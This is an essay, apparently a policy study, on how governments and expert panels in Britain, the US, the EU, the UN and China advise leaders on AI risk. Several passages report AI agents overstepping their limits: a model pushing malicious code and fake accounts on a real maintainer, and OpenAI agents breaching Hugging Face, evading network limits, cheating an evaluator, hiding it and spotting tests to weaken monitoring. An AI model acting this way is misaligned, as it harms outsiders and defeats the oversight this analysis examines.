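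Companies that give testers access to their models can also limit it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time with new models before release, while the cost of computing power was rising. In November 2026 the British government was still "offering" companies its evaluations. Governments can test a model without permission if anyone can download its weights. AISI found that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government will therefore probably be able to examine a rough equivalent of any leading model within a year, but by then everyone else will be able to use it too.

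American companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the NSA's reviews of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. Constantin (2026), summarizing that report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, the state has gained real power over the companies, which answers part of the complaint about consent. But that power has little legitimacy, because nobody outside can see which models failed, on what evidence, or whether every company faced the same test.

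The other weak point is that staff move between the institutes and the AI companies. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Britain's taskforce, and then led test design at the American institute. Jade Leung came to UK AISI from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Very few people can do this work, and most of them learned it at the companies, so a ban on such moves would leave the institutes short of testers. Still, staff who hope to join a company have a reason not to embarrass it. No published result appears to have been softened for this reason, but an outsider would have trouble telling.

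State testing can also put people at risk. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. No one came to harm. The institute had left the internet connected, as was then its normal practice, and was testing the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. To its credit, the institute published a report within days and has since changed its practice. But it had failed to contain a model while asking companies to contain theirs. In the same month,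 OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A state institute usually sees a finished model for a few weeks. It doesn't see how the company trained the model, what the staff argued about or what they use the model for. Someone has to be inside the company to learn that. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit, access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company compared them to the examiners who sit permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI may redact confidential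 material and ask for delays.

This is better access than either government's institute is known to have. But METR's position is less secure than a bank examiner's, because examiners work for the state and a bank has no right to send them away, whereas METR's staff are there because the company invited them. Bank examiners are also a standard example of cultural capture, and METR started closer to the industry than most of them do. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and the group grew out of Christiano's research centre.

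On 30 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The prime minister had just told MPs that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but he responded to Byrne by describing his recent conversations with the laboratories and did not address the redactions. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

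METR and the state institutes are probably more useful together than apart, because METR has more access inside companies and UK AISI has the official standing with a prime minister that METR lacks.

### A letter to the prime minister

That exchange with Byrne was part of the best-documented case of an institute's advice reaching a head of government. Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July 2026 and was preparing to chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On Saturday 28 November he phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On Sunday he received a four-page letter from UK AISI's directors, Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to Sunak. On Monday he read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other committees, and published the whole letter that afternoon.

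De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, told Burnham that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding them up. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read out the uncertainty along with the conclusion, which von der Leyen did not do with her forecast. But in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributes to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript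 those are Burnham's own words, spoken after he had stopped quoting.

The letter's main claim is a forecast, which no capability evaluation could establish. The institute had earned its credibility through measurement and was now using it to support a judgment about the future. It did have some relevant measurements. The letter warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and three days later the institute published evidence about one of them, monitoring. Companies increasingly use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning so that it can be stopped before it does damage. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested models before release and found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. In one test, described in AISI's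 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This is also a problem for the institute's own methods, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

Burnham responded by setting up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He also called for four international guardrails, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and proposed to agree a "Manchester Compact" on them during Britain's G20 year. It is hard to say how much of this he owed to the letter. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and the Budget had already set aside £500 million for AI testing, cyber-defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. He credited both the institute's advice and his conversations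 with the laboratories, telling MPs that "even they are becoming worried". The government's announcement mentions no one who doubted that AI was close to improving itself. Burnham seems to have found it reassuring that the institute and the executives agreed, although the institute depends on the same companies for much of what it knows.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. The companies had told the American government first and agreed with it what to publish and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. A state could check the claim more thoroughly than the public could.

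According to Constantin, the private talks with the NSA and CAISI had begun in the summer, and Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers.

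The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid". Martin (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Burnham's office also agreed with the NSA that the danger was neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

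Few claims in this subject can be checked as well as this one. A mathematical flaw is a flaw no matter who found it, and a competent cryptographer who has the argument can check it without access to the model. Nobody can do that with an extinction warning, or with the companies' extrapolation that more computing power might let them break encryption outright. The British confirmation is not fully independent, though. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, and he left it unclear whether British mathematicians had worked through the argument themselves.

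The codebreaking agencies did the checking, rather than the institute Sunak had founded. Both governments learned of the discovery because two companies tested their own models and chose to report what they found.

Anthropic and OpenAI then brought their own switch to the new cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, but the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse stressed that this deadline was not optional. The gap may be reasonable, because a national timetable has to allow for hospitals and power stations, but the public can't judge that without knowing which algorithms are affected.

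## Scientific panels: the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the EU panel

A head of government who gets a letter from one institute, as Andy Burnham did, can't easily tell whether scientists elsewhere would agree with it. The usual remedy is to appoint a panel of experts to read the research, debate it and write down what it supports. Three such panels now cover the dangers of AI: the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley commissioned; a United Nations (UN) panel; and one that helps enforce the European Union's AI Act. People tend to compare them with the UN's climate panel, though none works the way it does.

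### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau picks the authors, aiming for a spread of disciplines and regions. Outside experts comment on the first draft, governments and experts comment on the next, and the authors have to respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to about 78,000 comments. The IPCC also gives its words for probability fixed meanings, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent.

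The summary for policymakers comes next, and it is the only part most ministers will see. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that delegates from 195 governments have to approve it line by line. Authors can refuse wording that their chapters don't support, and delegates can refuse wording that their governments won't accept. The procedure is slow and often bad-tempered, but a minister whose delegation approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as somebody else's opinion.

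It also lets politics in. At an IPCC session in Berlin in 2014, governments cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making over-optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise, and they think the danger is greatest where scientists have to say how likely a future scenario is. That is much of what a leader wants to know about AI.

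The whole cycle takes five to seven years. If the countries at Bletchley had started one in November 2023, they could expect the result between late 2028 and late 2030.

### Bengio's report

They chose a much faster process. Yoshua Bengio's team presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and another in February 2026. Britain wrote the procedures by itself and gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control. More than 100 experts contributed to the current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only", and no government could veto any of the text.

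Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report mostly describes the range of their views, and its writers do not have to settle on one. Nominees to the interim version's advisory panel could also record a dissent, and Ireland's did, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative". This is more honest than forcing a consensus, but the chair still decides which views are serious enough to include.

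The speed has other drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues point out that the interim report covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out tools such as face recognition that already affect many people. It also covered risks but not benefits, which many governments care about at least as much. The writers used only published sources, some of them not peer-reviewed because the field moves too fast for journals, and had no way to use classified or proprietary data. A panel like this can therefore tell a minister what the research community knows, but not what a company has learned about its own unreleased model.

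The two full editions take similar positions on loss of control. The January 2025 edition described it as a hypothetical future event in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that existing systems couldn't cause this, but wide disagreement about the next several years, with some experts calling it implausible and others likely. The edition published a year later still judged that existing systems weren't capable of it, but said the relevant abilities were improving. It also reported that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to tell a test from real use, a problem UK AISI met in its own tests later that year.

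On misuse, the 2025 edition relied on test scores. In some experiments a model had done better than experts with internet access at planning how to make biological weapons, and one company had raised its own rating of the risk from low to medium. By 2026 the main evidence was companies' own precautions. Several had added safeguards before release because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. That is a reasonable basis for a company to act, but it gives a minister little information about how likely an attack is. The 2026 edition found that the evidence for several risks had "grown substantially" and that methods of managing them were "improving but insufficient".

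The United States backed the 2025 edition but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the 2026 one, which China, Britain and the EU supported. The text did not have to change as a result, because the nominees had no veto. Under the IPCC's rules, American delegates could have fought over individual sentences and might then have felt some obligation to the ones that survived, but here they could simply leave. The report has scientific authority without them, but its subject is largely the products of American companies, and the government with the most power over those companies no longer endorses it.

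The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy noted. Governments find such a report easier to support, but also easier to ignore.

### Forty experts for 193 countries

Most of the world had no part in Bengio's report. The UN General Assembly tried to correct this in August 2025 by creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's findings. The panel writes an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its members serve for three years, in a personal capacity.

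The secretary-general, António Guterres, chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted on the whole list. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote. The American delegate, who had asked for the vote, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The International AI Safety Report had come out nine days earlier without American backing, so the two refusals seem to reflect the same policy.

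Ukraine's objection was narrower and perhaps harder to answer. Its delegate said that Russia's nominee had close links to state institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists members from AI companies too, including a senior research director at Google DeepMind and a principal scientist at Microsoft. People who work at frontier laboratories know things that few professors do, which is a reason to include them, but the case would be stronger if outsiders could see how the panel handles any conflicts of interest.

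At the February meeting, the British delegate urged the UN panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. Governments could have set these rules themselves, as they do at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, where a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments couldn't agree on an extensive set of principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution instead.

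The panel nonetheless worked quickly, publishing a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to a summary by IISD, a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, they warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do. At the launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (UN (2026)).

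### Geneva and after

The panel presented the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first session of the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The recurring themes were the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, help with building computing capacity and skills, human rights, and the protection of children, but not loss of control. This was roughly what China and the developing countries had asked for in February, when the Chinese delegate called capacity-building a "core issue" for the panel. People who think extinction is the main danger must have seen the Geneva meeting as a diversion. Ministers from countries with no AI industry were probably being asked for the first time how the subject looked from there.

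Critics questioned the panel's independence. An article in Tech Policy Press observed that the report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. It also found no explanation of how the panel decides on content when members disagree, or whether governments filter the text as they do at the IPCC. Another writer in Tech Policy Press complained that the panel's definition of AI holds the machine responsible and leaves out the people who build it. On this view, Bengio's warnings about existential risk amount to "free advertising" for the industry. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

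The complaints about procedure are justified, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could meet most of them by publishing the sums and its members' interests. The "free advertising" charge fits less well with what the panel did next. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it issued a brief on the incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how agents in OpenAI's training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel's default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies, since a company can fix its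 network in a week and nobody yet knows how to fix the training reliably.

The evidence came from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so the panel checked the reasoning more than the facts. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), was bolder. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and it quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did break into real systems, but they did so during OpenAI's own tests.

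Within days, Bengio called at the Security Council for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He is entitled to that view and may well be right. But a panel that makes no recommendations loses some of the benefit of abstaining when its co-chair makes one the same week, because a government that dislikes licensing then has a reason to distrust the panel's assessment.

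### The EU's panel and its alerts

The EU's panel has the narrowest job and is the only one with formal powers. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint up to 60 experts for two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU and a few associated countries such as Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. In June 2026 the Commission appointed the full 60, including Bengio, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

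The EU panel's rules on independence are much stricter than the UN's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and requires them to publish declarations of interest that include close family. The Google DeepMind director on the UN panel could not sit on the EU panel. But one EU panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November. Because that agreement is with the organisation, the rule may not cover it, though it seems meant to prevent ties of this sort.

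The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out when members can use it. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes the necessary capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The procedure then runs like this:

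1. Any members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of the panel, which means 31 of 60, has to approve it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it, though the clock doesn't start until the Office considers the alert complete.
4. The Office either closes the alert or uses its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and asking the company for changes.

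An expert working on one of the panel's tasks can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if 20 members support the request. The AI Office must give reasons for refusing such a request, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested and not for alerts they prepare unprompted. These rules favour the work the Commission wants done, though they don't stop a determined majority.

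The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's full powers to enforce them started a year later. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. It did not appoint any members until June 2026, so the panel existed for only about two of those twelve months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the panel was appointed.

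The panel doesn't seem to have issued an alert yet. The Commission mentions none in its accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026, but alerts go through a secure channel and the Commission can withhold confidential material, so there may have been one that wasn't made public. Alerts are meant to draw officials' attention to a danger, and officials already knew about the danger after the summer's break-ins, which could explain why the panel sent none. The power to issue alerts would matter more for a danger that specialists had noticed but newspapers hadn't reported.

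### Legitimacy, speed and who acted

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to everyone, so they proposed two. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments helped to write the text, as at the IPCC, and independent scientists would produce a quick annual report on advanced AI alone. They warned that a purely scientific panel under the UN might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the commitment that comes from governments' involvement.

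The UN built something close to what they warned against. Their worry about dilution looks wrong so far, since the September brief is as blunt about loss of control as anything in Bengio's own report. Their other worry looks right, because governments voted for the panel's members but have not publicly approved any of its text, so no minister is committed to it. The vote gave the panel some legitimacy, though the United States rejected even that.

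Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two bodies share some advisers, but the panels overlap more than they had in mind. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. He is an obvious choice for each, but a leader who hears the same warning from all three should not count it as three independent opinions.

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out two months before Mythos Preview and five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so by the summer it was out of date on the two subjects ministers most wanted to hear about. An annual report can't keep up with models that arrive every few weeks. Short briefs on single events, like the one the UN panel released in September as an "advance unedited version", are a better way to stay current, but they get less review.

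There are few documented cases of a leader or minister acting on these reports, and the clearest involves the EU panel, which has the narrowest remit. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the Commission's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The experts made the inquiry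 sharper, though they didn't cause it. Unlike a report, such questions require an answer from the companies.

Von der Leyen's 2025 forecast is a less flattering case. The Commission later cited Bengio for it, but four months before her speech his team had published a report stating that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The report's advisory panel included an EU nominee. Her office knew of Bengio, but either it did not know his report's main point about timing or nobody there thought it belonged in a speech.

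Access explains part of this. In Geneva, the scientists presented their findings to ministers. At the G7 summit in Évian a few weeks earlier, as Brookings noted, the heads of the AI companies had sat at the leaders' table.

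## China: scientists and the Politburo

Andy Burnham published UK AISI's letter the day after he received it, but Xi Jinping, who leads the Chinese Communist Party as well as the state, takes most of his advice in private. Outsiders can sometimes learn which scientist spoke to him and read an official summary of what he said afterwards, but the advice itself almost never becomes public.

### How advice reaches Xi

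The most visible channel is the collective study session of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. About every six weeks they meet to study a single subject. One or more academics or think-tank experts lecture and then Xi gives a speech, according to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, describes the sessions as two-hour meetings on topics that the general secretary considers a priority, so Xi has already decided that a subject matters before the experts speak. The scholar Yiyi Lu wrote in 2007 that leaders also use the sessions to send signals to lower officials, build agreement at the top and improve their own image, as quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the official report on an earlier session.

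Scientists also sit on state committees. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, belonged to one that the government formed in 2018 to help carry out its national AI plan. In 2019 the science ministry set up another on AI governance, chaired by the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan. Ministries also have their own think tanks, such as the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped organise safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

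A few scientists can write to the leader directly. In March 1986 four of them urged Deng Xiaoping to start a national programme in advanced technology. Deng approved the idea within days, and the resulting 863 Programme ran for three decades. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao wrote to Xi about his 20 years of teaching at Tsinghua, and Xi sent a warm reply about training talent and making China self-reliant in science. Some foreign commentators took this as a sign that Xi was listening to Yao about catastrophic risk. He may have been, but that was not the subject of the published reply.

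### The lectures of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI. Gao gave the lecture at the first, on 31 October 2018. Xi's speech was overwhelmingly about growth, industry and mastering core technologies. Near the end he called for "analysis and prevention of potential risks" and said that China must ensure AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". In 2021 Gao co-authored a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, including that people could not control it. Nobody outside knows whether he raised these risks with the Politburo in 2018.

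Another lecture that month is better documented. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke to the standing committee of China's parliament five days before Gao's session. According to CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a summary by an Indian think tank, he told the legislators to set their goals for AI "rationally", to expect a long and arduous process, and to develop the core technologies at home. Experts can evidently use such lectures to lower expectations.

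Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in pattern recognition, lectured at the second session on 25 April 2025. The state news agency Xinhua reported that he made "suggestions for work", but not what they were. Xi's speech again dealt mainly with chips, software, data and talent. Xinhua gave the speech six paragraphs, one of them about danger. In that paragraph, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

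This is stronger than what he said in 2018, though it ends with the same demand that AI be safe, reliable and controllable. The translations differ because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It can refer to a model that escapes its developers, a foreign cyber-attack or an online post that the party dislikes, so a Western reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document has to work out from the context which is meant.

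*Stabilization and 'Struggle'*, from the American think tank Jamestown Foundation, interprets the 2025 session as part of the party's plan to withstand foreign pressure, with AI as one more field in which China must rely on itself. Chinese officials seem to have understood it similarly. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes provincial leaders rushing to show they agreed with Xi's call for home-grown technology.

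### The scientists who warn of catastrophe

Four Chinese academics have been prominent in international debates about extreme AI risk. Yao won the Turing Award in 2000. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, where Xue Lan also works. Zeng Yi is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xi studied at Tsinghua, and Cross would expect established standing of this kind to help.

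Zhang and Zeng signed the extinction statement of May 2023, and in July Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. China also nominated Zeng to the advisory panel of Yoshua Bengio's interim report. In 2024 Yao, Zhang and Xue wrote an article in *Science* with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, warning of an irreversible loss of human control.

Yao and Zhang also convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The first meeting took place at an English country house in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" for AI. Under these, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, take steps to gain undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber-attacks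 on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities.

The scientists based the red lines mostly on theory and shared judgment. Some Chinese evidence followed in December 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, from Alibaba and Meta, had made working copies of themselves in 90 and 50 per cent of trials. The researchers had told the models to do it and given them the tools, so the result shows ability but gives no reason to think that a model would try unprompted. Unlike most of the warnings that Sunak heard, the result could be checked by other laboratories, since anyone can download the models.

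In February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, several of the same people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Xue, Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying were among its leading figures. At its launch it was a network of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks, and its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. It had no testing operation comparable to UK AISI's. This arrangement suited scientists who wanted to take part in international meetings, but it gave Xi no independent source of measurements.

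Contacts through less official channels have continued. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. It is much easier to document what Chinese researchers tell Western ones than what they tell their own government.

### Safety language in official documents

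On 30 May 2023 a meeting chaired by Xi called for efforts to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", according to The Hindu's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures*. The meeting also called for safeguarding "political security", which in party usage means above all the party's hold on power. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on the same day, but neither event could have caused the other.

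Official language then moved closer to the scientists'. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. That September a national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, whose list of dangers includes AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

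The framework is the best evidence for the scientists' influence. Earlier Chinese rules were mostly about data, algorithms and AI-generated content, and two of the dangers the framework lists closely match the red lines from Beijing six months before. However, the same ideas were common in English-language papers that the drafters could read for themselves. Settling the question would require a draft, meeting minutes or an interview with someone who was there, the kind of evidence Haas collected on ozone.

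Xue's influence is easier to show in a smaller case. In 2019 his committee wrote a set of nonbinding governance principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable, and published them under its own name.

In 2021, two Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on blockchain that cited Xi's speech at a 2019 study session on the subject. This shows that ministries follow Xi, but not whether the session's lecturer influenced him or told him what he already wanted to hear. Similarly, an amended Cybersecurity Law has committed the state since January 2026 to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, which resembles Xi's speech of April 2025. It is harder to say who first persuaded Xi or his speechwriters.

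### Did rivalry sideline the experts?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William & Mary, Kalish (2025) uses the theory of epistemic communities to ask why AI safety researchers had no lasting influence on policy in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish thinks the researchers had many of the features of an epistemic community that Haas describes, but that competition between the great powers held them back. Biden's government was receptive at first, but political division, pressure to deregulate and the wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage then took over. In China, the state supported ethical principles and gave experts places in its institutions, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first.

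The American half of this fits events after 2024 well, since Trump regularly cites China as a reason not to slow down. Rivalry is a less convincing explanation for the Chinese half. The Chinese government wants chatbots to follow the party line because it is worried about its own citizens, and it would presumably want the same if America had no AI industry.

Another difficulty for the argument is that Cold War arms controllers had their greatest success during a far more dangerous rivalry than this one. They succeeded because each superpower came to think that some limits on weapons made it safer too. Competition may therefore determine which proposals governments accept. The leading country would lose its lead by pausing training, and the country behind would suspect a trick. Setting up a way to warn each other about accidents requires both countries to give up very little, and the two governments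 agreed to do so in 2026.

### The channel for AI incidents

Biden's officials held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of risk. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

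When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States proposed the incident channel. By early September it had also suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyber-attacks (Reuters, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and afterwards said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The two sides kept American limits on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xi was in Washington within days,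 and on 26 September both governments announced the channel, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

Bessent and He are economic officials, and public accounts of the talks name no scientist, testing institute or AI company that advised either of them. Former American officials had argued in July that talks would give Washington useful insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026), but nothing shows that Bessent was acting on their advice. Unofficial dialogues on AI and national security had also been running for years, and R. David Edelman, a former White House official, had taken part in one for seven (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026). These meetings may have helped lead to the official talks, and so may the break-in at Hugging Face that summer, which gave both governments a concrete incident to think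 about.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks the proposal is promising because it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun lists what it would need, including named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Lim and Kok also recall a bad precedent from 1999, when American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

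The channel's scope is still vague. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent later described a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as serious, or what the recipient of a warning should do (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

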